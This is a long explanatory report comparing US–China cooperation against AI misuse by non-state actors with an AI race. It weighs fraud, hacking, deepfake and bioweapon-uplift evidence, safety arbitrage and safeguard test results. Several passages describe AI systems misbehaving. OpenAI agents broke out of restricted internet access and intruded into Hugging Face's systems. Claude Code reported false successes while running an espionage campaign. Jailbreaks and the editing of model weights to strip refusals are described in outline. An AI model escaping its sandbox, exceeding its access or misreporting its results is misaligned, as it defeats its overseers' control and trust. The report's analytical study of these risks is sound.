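# US–China cooperation against AI misuse by non-state actors, compared with an AI race: which protects citizens better, and at what cost

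## What do cooperation and an AI race each mean?

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both governments fear that criminals, terrorists and lone attackers will use such systems against the public, and each wants its own country to lead in building them. They can work together against people who might misuse AI, or each can prioritize speed and gaining an advantage over the other, which is what people usually mean by an AI race.

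In a television interview on 14 May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued for both cooperating with China on AI and staying ahead of it. He was in Beijing for a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead". Avcioglu (2026), in *US can hold AI talks with China*, quoted him doubting that the same discussions would happen if China were as far ahead. He also called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" in the interview, which Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

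Bessent has continued to pursue both policies. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September to open a government dialogue on AI. In November he travelled to China for the summit meant to advance it. In the same week, the US Commerce Department's export office tightened limits on Chinese access to American chips, under a rule that BIS (2026) described as written "by and at the direction of" Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council. So the open question is mostly how much of each policy to pursue, and which parts.

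### The basic terms

A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government, such as a gang that wants to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. A gang that works for a government, or with its support, is a state-backed attacker. Cooperation against state-backed attackers is harder, because few governments will help a rival catch their own hackers. Bessent's protocol concerned only non-state actors.

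Suppose the gang has an AI system search the hospital's network for weak points. This is misuse, a person's deliberate use of an AI system to harm others. An AI system that acts harmfully unprompted is a separate problem. How much the misuse matters depends on uplift, or how much more harm the gang can do with AI than with other available tools. Kyle Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* gives examples of possible uplift. Hundreds or thousands of AI agents could look for security holes in parallel. A model could write phishing messages tailored to each victim, or guide an unskilled person through making a biological weapon.

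The gang may start with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time, such as the newest version of Claude, GPT or Gemini. It will face safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks (refusals, filters, account checks and restricted access). Six American companies promised more safeguards in September 2026, when they signed a voluntary one-page accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's contents, including internal controls to monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical threats.

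If the gang is blocked there, it can download an open-weight model. The weights are the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves, and once they are public the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw the copies. Most people who use open-weight models have ordinary reasons. According to Chan's (2026) congressional testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Attackers practise safety arbitrage when they pick the least restricted model that can do the job. Chan's testimony describes a subtler version, in which a sophisticated attacker splits a job between American and Chinese models to evade detection.

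Export controls, which are part of the rivalry between the two governments, are limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or model access abroad. Before the November rule, a Chinese company that could not buy certain chips could still rent time on them in a third country. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

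Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. American security agencies acknowledge that it is a legitimate research technique, but in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they say six Chinese companies have used it on American models on an industrial scale and in violation of the terms of use, likely with their government's awareness. Bessent told Congress that the word was a polite scientific term for stealing, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Chan testified that the campaigns are serious, but that copying improves a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories also make real advances of their own.

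Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies have used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term includes the existing legal definition of AI, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), so a US "super intelligence" policy is not necessarily about machines more intelligent than people.

### How far cooperation can go

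The least demanding form of cooperation is talk, including an emergency line, because neither side has to change how its companies behave. Chan describes a case where talk alone could matter, in which a group attacks one country and makes the attack seem to come from the other. Officials who can reach each other quickly have a chance to identify the source before anyone retaliates.

Sharing information requires more from the governments. Chan's list of what they could exchange includes examples of prompts and outputs from attempted misuse, patterns of behaviour, likely aims, and possibly the identity of the people involved. A description of a new trick for getting past a filter helps every defender without naming anyone, but a list of suspects gives a foreign police force names it can act on.

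Another form of cooperation is common safeguards, under which models in both countries refuse the same dangerous requests. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from just before the May summit, Chan proposed non-binding guidelines for cyber, chemical and biological assistance. The two countries could also act in parallel, each adopting safeguards for its own reasons and sharing methods without trading concessions.

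The most extensive form of cooperation would be binding limits, such as a treaty that might cap the training of certain models or forbid the release of their weights. Each side would then need a way to check that the other was complying. Michael O'Hanlon, who replied to Chan in the Brookings collection, points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make traditional arms control easier, and that a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention has been hard to find. Before the summit, Chan thought neither side was likely to accept binding limits on its capabilities, though he was writing specifically about military AI.

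When two countries are said to have "agreed" on something, the agreement can fall almost anywhere on this scale. Bessent said after Trump and Xi's November meeting that the two had agreed humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in the written statements from the talks.

### Three things "racing" can mean

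The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Some of its policies aim to speed up building, through quicker permits for data centres and chip factories, a bigger electricity grid and more trained workers. Others aim to deny the rival what it needs, chiefly through stricter enforcement of export controls. A third group deregulates at home, under the heading "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". The plan also includes policies that would protect people whether or not America leads, among them biosecurity, testing of frontier models and stronger defences for critical infrastructure.

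People who favour one of these often reject another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that AI development should go slowly enough to leave time to improve safeguards and let outside evaluators check them. He also wants democratic countries to keep their lead over China (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*), so he asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. He therefore supports denial but opposes building at full speed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the US would lose its edge under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Trump also opposes any slowdown, but his administration licenses the sale to China of the H200, an advanced chip from the American company Nvidia. His policy strongly favours speed and light regulation but only partly pursues denial.

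*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who play down the American dispute and think both camps want to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, says of the American companies that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". A commentary in the same paper, *US AI ‘speed debate’ should overcome Cold War mentality*, rejects the idea of a race and proposes exchanges on model testing, major risks and malicious misuse.

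China still competes hard. Chan's testimony describes "several different AI races" there, for efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines such as robots. It describes less official interest in being first to build an AI with general human abilities. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through US export controls. For Beijing, then, racing mainly means building AI, spreading its use and overcoming those controls.

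How easily cooperation can be combined with racing depends on the form each takes. The two governments can keep an emergency line open even under the strictest chip controls. Common safeguards are also compatible with chip controls, but deregulation makes them harder to agree on, because a government that requires nothing of its own companies can promise little on their behalf. A binding cap on training contradicts the goal of building faster.

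Much of the public argument compares different pairs of these options. Someone could consistently think that cooperation looks plainly safer when an emergency line is compared with an unregulated sprint, and that the race does when continued chip controls are compared with a treaty China might break. The American senators Semafor quoted after the May summit seem to have had different forms of cooperation in mind. Andy Kim spoke of a "baseline relationship" between the two powers and James Lankford of "some kind of international agreement", while Richard Blumenthal feared intellectual property theft. That fear is some reason to oppose technical exchanges but very little reason to oppose an emergency line.

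### How to measure protection

A policy protects citizens better if it lowers the expected total of deaths, injuries, financial loss and loss of liberty among ordinary people in both countries over a stated period. That total reflects both the attacks the policy prevents and any harm it causes, such as intrusive surveillance or a greater risk of war.

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. To use invented numbers, if an engineered disease has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and a safeguard that halves the chance reduces it by 50. This method puts rare catastrophes and everyday fraud on one scale, but the probabilities of catastrophes are guesses, and reasonable people can differ about them by a factor of ten or more. People also don't agree on how to weigh a death against a stolen pension or a wrongful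 arrest. Listing the four kinds of harm side by side is therefore more honest than adding them up.

A comparison has to state the period it covers because the answer can change with it. Chan testified that export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term. If so, any protection the controls give could look good over two years but poor over ten.

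National advantage is different from protection, and is usually measured by comparing models. One Mozilla report, cited in Mint's *America versus China*, put the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, 4.4 months behind the top closed American ones. That gap doesn't measure harm to citizens, so the American lead could double in a year when losses to AI-assisted fraud also doubled. The Action Plan says that winning will bring prosperity and security to "the American people". This is a prediction that advantage will protect Americans, and it does not cover Chinese citizens.

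The prediction may still be right in particular cases. Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious software flaws in the spring of 2026, and Lawder reported that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix theirs. If the country with the strongest model finds the flaws first, its banks have some months to fix them before criminals get a model as good. A leader may also spread its own safety standards, which Bessent said he hoped to do. The lead protects people only if the banks install the fixes in the first case and other countries adopt the standards in the second.

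### The two arguments in outline

The argument for cooperating against shared threats comes from unofficial talks that the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019. Four participants make it together: Chan and O'Hanlon from the American side, and Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng from the Chinese side. Most of the best models and the largest computing clusters are in the two countries, and both countries are targets. An attacker will use whichever system is least restricted, so strict rules in one country still leave its people exposed to models from the other. Preventing such attacks is therefore in each government's own interest and, in Qi's words, "not a concession to geopolitical rivals". The two governments don't need to trust each other in general, and they can begin with small, specific measures while they continue to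 compete. The four participants differ on how much this would achieve. Zheng calls cooperation between the two countries necessary but "far from sufficient", because AI spreads too easily for any two governments to contain, and wants it to grow into a wider international system. O'Hanlon doubts that the measures will work unless the major powers stop using advanced technology against one another.

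The argument that racing is necessary starts from what a powerful rival could do. Bessent told an audience in Washington on 8 September 2026 that if China pulled away in AI "then nothing else would matter", including the American defence budget (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). On this view, a country that falls behind can no longer protect its citizens from anyone, whether a foreign state or a criminal with a foreign model, and has little to bargain with when it asks for safeguards. Trump also posted in September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (Business Standard, *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China*, 2026). On 20 November, just after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent tied the argument to misuse. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already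 using in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

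## How much harm does AI misuse by non-state actors do?

Most recorded misuse of AI is fraud, sexual images made without consent, and hacking for money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, found many documented cases of each but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The harm people fear most is a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to make. No such attack is known to have happened, so the evidence about it comes from experiments and forecasts.

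### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count complaints that referred to AI separately. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that there were 22,364 of these among about a million complaints, and that they accounted for more than $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses. AI therefore figured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. Total losses were 26% higher than the year before.

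The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams accounted for about 70% of the AI-related losses, or $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. These scams tend to cost victims a lot whatever tools the scammer uses, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes a scam twice as lucrative.

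The figure depends on what victims notice. A pensioner who never realises that a scammer cloned her grandson's voice won't mention AI in her complaint, and the FBI accepts that its total may be too low. Other victims probably blame AI for well-written messages that a person wrote. Even a perfect count of losses in scams that used AI would overstate the losses AI added, because it would include money that scammers would have stolen anyway. If a scammer steals $10,000 with a cloned voice and would have stolen $8,000 with an ordinary phone call, AI added $2,000 to the loss.

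China's Ministry of Public Security said that police solved 294,000 telephone and online fraud cases in 2024, a total that isn't limited to fraud using AI. In August 2023, the ministry gave a figure specific to AI, reporting 79 solved cases involving face-swapping and 515 arrests. Counts of solved cases can rise because police work harder or fall because gangs move abroad, and they can't be converted into losses. The official figures therefore don't show whether Americans or Chinese people lose more to AI-assisted fraud.

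### Extortion and other hacking

For hacking, the best public evidence comes from companies that catch attackers using their services. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. These demands are weak evidence of what victims lost, because the victims may not have paid.

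In February 2026, Amazon described a wider campaign in which a Russian-speaking person or small group used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Amazon judged that the attackers wanted money and had limited technical skill. They got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages, and usually moved on when a target was better defended. AI seems to have increased the scale of their attacks more than the sophistication. Ordinary precautions would have stopped much of the campaign, even without an agreement between governments.

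Company reports cover only the cases that a company chose to publish, and they miss attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines. The same AI tools also help defenders find and fix flaws. Bengio and colleagues concluded that criminals and state-backed attackers both use AI in their operations, but left open whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

### Sexual deepfakes

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated in February 2026 that people had turned images of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. The estimate comes from surveys of children, scaled up to each country's population. It leaves out children who don't know a deepfake of them exists, and probably some who were too ashamed to report one.

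Such images come from mainstream products as well as specialist "nudify" apps. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample. It counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so many of the images were not explicit.

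These offenders are all non-state actors, but few resemble the gangs and terrorists that officials discuss at summits. Some are the victim's classmates or former partners. Sharing intelligence on suspects would do almost nothing to stop teenagers with an app, but a filter in the app would stop many of them. Measured in money, this harm is very small.

### Terrorists and lone attackers

There are few known cases of terrorists using AI. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people, and federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look up information on explosives. Both attackers died. It is unclear how much AI helped either of them, since people built bombs from public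 information long before chatbots existed.

No AI-enabled biological attack had taken place by February 2026, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. David Manheim, who runs a research organisation on long-term risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to make a biological weapon, but the worry is that AI could supply the expertise.

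### Biological and chemical weapons

Researchers test that worry with controlled uplift studies. They give one group AI models and the internet, give a similar group only the internet, and compare the results. Without the second group, they would credit AI with knowledge that anyone can find through a search engine.

Early studies found little effect from AI, including two described in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4, its leading model at the time. RAND, an American research organisation, found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without AI.

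Newer models help much more, at least with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and set them eight groups of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the eight groups, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of those.

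Novices with AI scored 28% on a test of troubleshooting in virology and experts scored 22%, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported. The novices' lead is less impressive than it sounds, because both groups got most of the test wrong and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Two other results are more worrying. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. And 89.6% of participants told Zhang and colleagues that they had little difficulty getting sensitive information, despite the models' safeguards.

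None of those participants had to make anything. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them had the internet, and half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked without a teacher, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

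Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

AI may still have helped despite that result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A fourfold benefit like the one on screen therefore looks unlikely for laboratory novices using mid-2025 models.

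The gap between paper and laboratory was so wide partly because hands-on skill is hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The models also made mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND reviewed the transcripts and also found that the AI frequently gave incorrect advice, as Homeland Security News Wire noted. The trial's models are now well over a year old, and newer models can correct bad advice fairly quickly, but the lack of hands-on skill will remain an obstacle for longer.

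For newer models, the main public evidence comes from developers, who test their own products on small groups of scientists. In April 2026, Anthropic published its results for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, a safety document. Twelve PhD biologists with the model and six with only the internet had 16 hours to write a laboratory plan for making a virus. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the plan fail. The plans written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than the internet-only plans but still contained 4.3 errors on average, compared with 6.6 for plans written with an earlier Anthropic model. Nobody produced a complete plan, and even a perfect one would be difficult to carry out.

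The evidence on chemical weapons is thinner. In June 2026 Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who used a later model, Mythos 5, with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. The plans looked plausible but had gaps that the model could not close. A comparison group of three people can't support a precise estimate of the uplift.

Some of the strongest evidence of uplift comes from a defensive exercise in which Anthropic asked teams to work out how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included plant disease specialists. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart.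 No team in either exercise worked without AI, so the time saved is the graders' guess. If the finding holds, trained scientists working outside their own field may gain the most from AI.

Expert panels remain less alarmed. The biologists who tried to develop weapon scenarios with Mythos 5.1 rated its uplift at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. One chemist rated it zero. In June, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models. In an outside review of the September assessment, MCNAIR urged the company to run larger human trials and work with third parties on tests and independent risk assessments.

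In these studies, AI helped novices greatly with written problems, but its benefit to them in the laboratory was modest and uncertain. It gave scientists real but incomplete help with planning on paper. The large laboratory trial tested only novices. People with some university training may benefit more, because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers.

### Everyday harm and rare catastrophe

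Fraud happens thousands of times a day, and each case does limited harm. An engineered pandemic may never happen, but a single one could do more damage than decades of fraud. A forecasting study allows a rough comparison of the expected harm from each.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. They asked for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

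Multiplying each probability by the smallest outbreak that would qualify gives the expected harm for the year:

| Probability | Expected deaths (100,000 × probability) | Expected damage ($1 trillion × probability) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (lower quartile) | 5 | $50 million |
| 0.3% (median) | 300 | $3 billion |
| 1% (upper quartile) | 1,000 | $10 billion |

AI-related fraud losses reported to the FBI were $893 million. An outbreak will almost certainly not happen, but the expected damage from one is more than three times those losses at the median forecast, about one-eighteenth of them at the lower quartile, and about 11 times them at the upper quartile. The forecasters were careful and well informed, yet the upper-quartile estimate is about 200 times the lower, so which harm matters more depends on whose forecast one believes.

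The forecast covers outbreaks from any human cause, including laboratory accidents, with or without AI, which biases the comparison against fraud. At the median, AI would have to account for about 30% of the outbreak risk for its expected damage to match the fraud total. The table also assumes the smallest outbreak that qualifies, which biases the comparison the other way. At the same 0.3% probability, an outbreak that killed 10 million people would mean 30,000 expected deaths.

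Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how the risk would change if AI became much more useful in the laboratory. The forecasters imagined a repeat of the novice trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% without it. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. That increase would add at least $4 billion a year in expected damage, or 400 expected deaths. No laboratory trial has yet found that AI helps this much.

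These probabilities are so uncertain because there is no record of similar attacks from which to calculate a rate. Forecasters have to guess how many people want to cause a pandemic, how many of them could get the materials, and how much AI would help with the steps they can't do. Forecasters are not very good at estimating even how much AI would help. The median forecaster Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 27% of the novices with AI to finish the core tasks, and the median virologist expected 40%, but only 5.2% did. After seeing this result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

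Someone who accepts the upper-quartile forecast should judge cooperation and racing mostly by how each changes the chance of a pandemic. Under the lower-quartile forecast, fraud, extortion and sexual abuse should matter more, and a policy's effects on them would show up much sooner.

### Criminals and state-backed attackers

Published statistics do not separate AI-enabled harm by non-state attackers from harm by state-backed ones, so the available evidence is a collection of individual cases. The FBI's total is a count of complaints, and fraud victims seldom know who took their money.

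Anthropic published the best-known state-backed case in November 2025. It said with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers had pretended to be a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The group got into a small number of its targets. The AI also reported some false successes, such as login details that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little technical evidence for others to check the attribution, and Beijing denies sponsoring such attacks.

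The criminal cases reported by Anthropic and Amazon involved at least 17 organisations and more than 600 devices. Any estimate of criminals' share of the harm based on such cases would depend on whether one counted campaigns, victims or money. Criminals very probably account for most of the recorded money taken from ordinary people, because fraud is much more common than espionage. State-backed attackers matter more for stolen secrets and for access to power grids or telephone networks, but those losses have no agreed monetary value and often aren't made public.

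The record is also skewed, because American companies publish many of the detailed reports and are much more likely to expose Chinese, Russian or North Korean hackers than American ones. The US government is no more likely than China's to publish a list of its own operations. China also makes accusations, such as its Ministry of State Security's claim in October 2025 that the US National Security Agency had hacked the centre that keeps China's national time.

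The line between state and non-state attackers is often unclear. Qi Haotian, in his reply to Chan, points out that the two domains "are not insulated from one another", because models, data, skilled people and open-source tools move between them. Governments also hire outsiders. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two police officers and employees of the private company i-Soon. Prosecutors alleged that i-Soon sometimes hacked on the orders of Chinese security agencies, and at other times hacked on its own initiative and then tried to sell the agencies what it had stolen, for roughly $10,000 to $75,000 per email inbox.

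State and non-state misuse can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities, and that their wages helped fund the North Korean government. To the employer, this looks like ordinary fraud. American and British officials have also long accused Russia of leaving ransomware gangs alone as long as they attack foreigners. A gang tolerated in this way takes no orders from the government, but it depends on the government's decision not to arrest it.

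An agreement limited to non-state actors would leave each government to decide which hackers count as non-state. It would work best against people neither government employs or finds useful, such as a lone attacker seeking a pathogen or a scam gang that robs both Americans and Chinese people.

### AI agents with no malicious user

Some AI-driven attacks have no attacker in the usual sense. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, found an intruder in its systems. An AI agent system had run the intrusion from start to finish and reached some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

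The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had restricted their access to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that they got out by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's program for handling code packages. They then used an opening that a customer had left on another company's platform to set up a base there for the main attack.

Nobody had asked the agents to rob or blackmail Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The incident therefore doesn't count as misuse or belong in a total of harm by non-state actors. Safeguards against misuse might not have prevented it, because refusals and account checks are designed to stop dangerous customers, and no such customer was involved.

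Escaped agents are still a risk that the two countries share, because they can reach a computer in Shanghai as easily as one in New York. An intrusion by an escaped agent can also look like a deliberate attack. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Both companies are based in the United States. If the agents had come from a Chinese laboratory, American officials might have spent those five days assuming that Beijing had ordered the attack.

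## Can one country's safeguards protect people without the other's?

One country's safeguards can protect people in both countries as long as only that country's models can do a dangerous task. Once a less guarded model can do it too, attackers can switch to it. Most recent estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, and Chinese developers often publish the weights.

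### How safety arbitrage works

Suppose an attacker wants code that will break into a company's network. They rule out the models too weak to write it, try the others or ask other criminals about them, and use the one that refuses least. The public's protection therefore equals the lowest block rate among the capable models, however high the average is.

The table uses invented numbers. American models initially block 95% of harmful requests and Chinese models block 60%, so the attacker picks a Chinese model.

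| US models block | Chinese models block | Average | Requests that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 40 in 100 |
| 99% | 60% | 79.5% | 40 in 100 |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 5 in 100 |

If American companies raise their rate to 99%, the average improves by two points, but nobody is safer from this attacker. Seven-eighths of the successful requests disappear if Chinese companies match the original American rate.

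Attackers can also reword a request and try again. If each try had an independent chance of success, an attacker facing a 60% block rate would have a 64% chance of getting through within two tries. At a 95% block rate, the attacker would need 14 tries to have better than even odds. A company that runs its own model may notice 14 suspicious requests and close the account, so refusals protect people better when the company also monitors how its model is used.

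An attacker can run an open-weight model on their own or rented computers, where the developer sees nothing, and can alter the weights to weaken the model's refusals. Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3 this way. The Beijing company Z.ai had released it as an open-weight model in August 2026. The altered copy kept most of its normal abilities, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The lowest block rate therefore falls to nearly zero for every task the downloaded model can do, even if every other model refuses.

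If the network attack is too hard for the best open-weight model, the attacker still has to get past a company's safeguards. Those safeguards matter most for tasks that only the best closed models can do.

Real attackers don't always search this carefully. The criminals in the Anthropic and Amazon cases used commercial AI services, although they could have downloaded a model. They may have wanted a more capable tool or a more convenient one. The arbitrage model probably describes a patient, skilled attacker better than an impulsive one. Stricter American safeguards will still stop some people whatever China does.

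### How much the safeguards differ

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, is the US government's main tester of AI models. In September 2025 it compared American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models to 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The announcement was partly promotional, and in it the Commerce Secretary declared that "American AI dominates", but such a wide gap is hard to explain by presentation.

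Some Chinese safeguards have improved since then. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 requests for help with clearly malicious or unauthorised hacking. They repeated the requests using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed.

It did much worse when the request looked like ordinary technical work. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack, with up to 300 turns for each, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

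CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, but tested the American models with the filters that public users face. That is a fair comparison for an attacker who downloads GLM-5.2, though Z.ai's online service may block more requests. CAISI also left the model's weights unaltered, so its results understate what someone could get by editing the weights.

In tests by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Refusing that often can also hinder defenders, because a security team checking its own network needs help with many of the same tasks.

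Evaluations of the Kimi models from Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, had similar results. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a risk evaluation in which Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests to make biological weapons. In July, the British and American testing institutes found that the safeguards on its successor, Kimi K3, did not stop the model from attempting offensive hacking. In a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and the whole attack in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

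The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, but the institutes had switched off those models' outer layer of safeguards to measure their full ability. A member of the public would have found it much harder to get that help from an American service than from Kimi K3.

GLM-5.3 looks no stricter. The security firm Irregular found that it refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in that result, though Irregular's finding is consistent with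 it.

These tests used different tasks and different definitions of a refusal, so none of their percentages can directly replace the invented 95% and 60%. The American services were stricter in all of them. For hacking, the Chinese figure may be well below 60% when the attacker doesn't state a criminal purpose.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The lag between American and Chinese models determines how long American safeguards can work alone. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI based this estimate on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

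To combine them, CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

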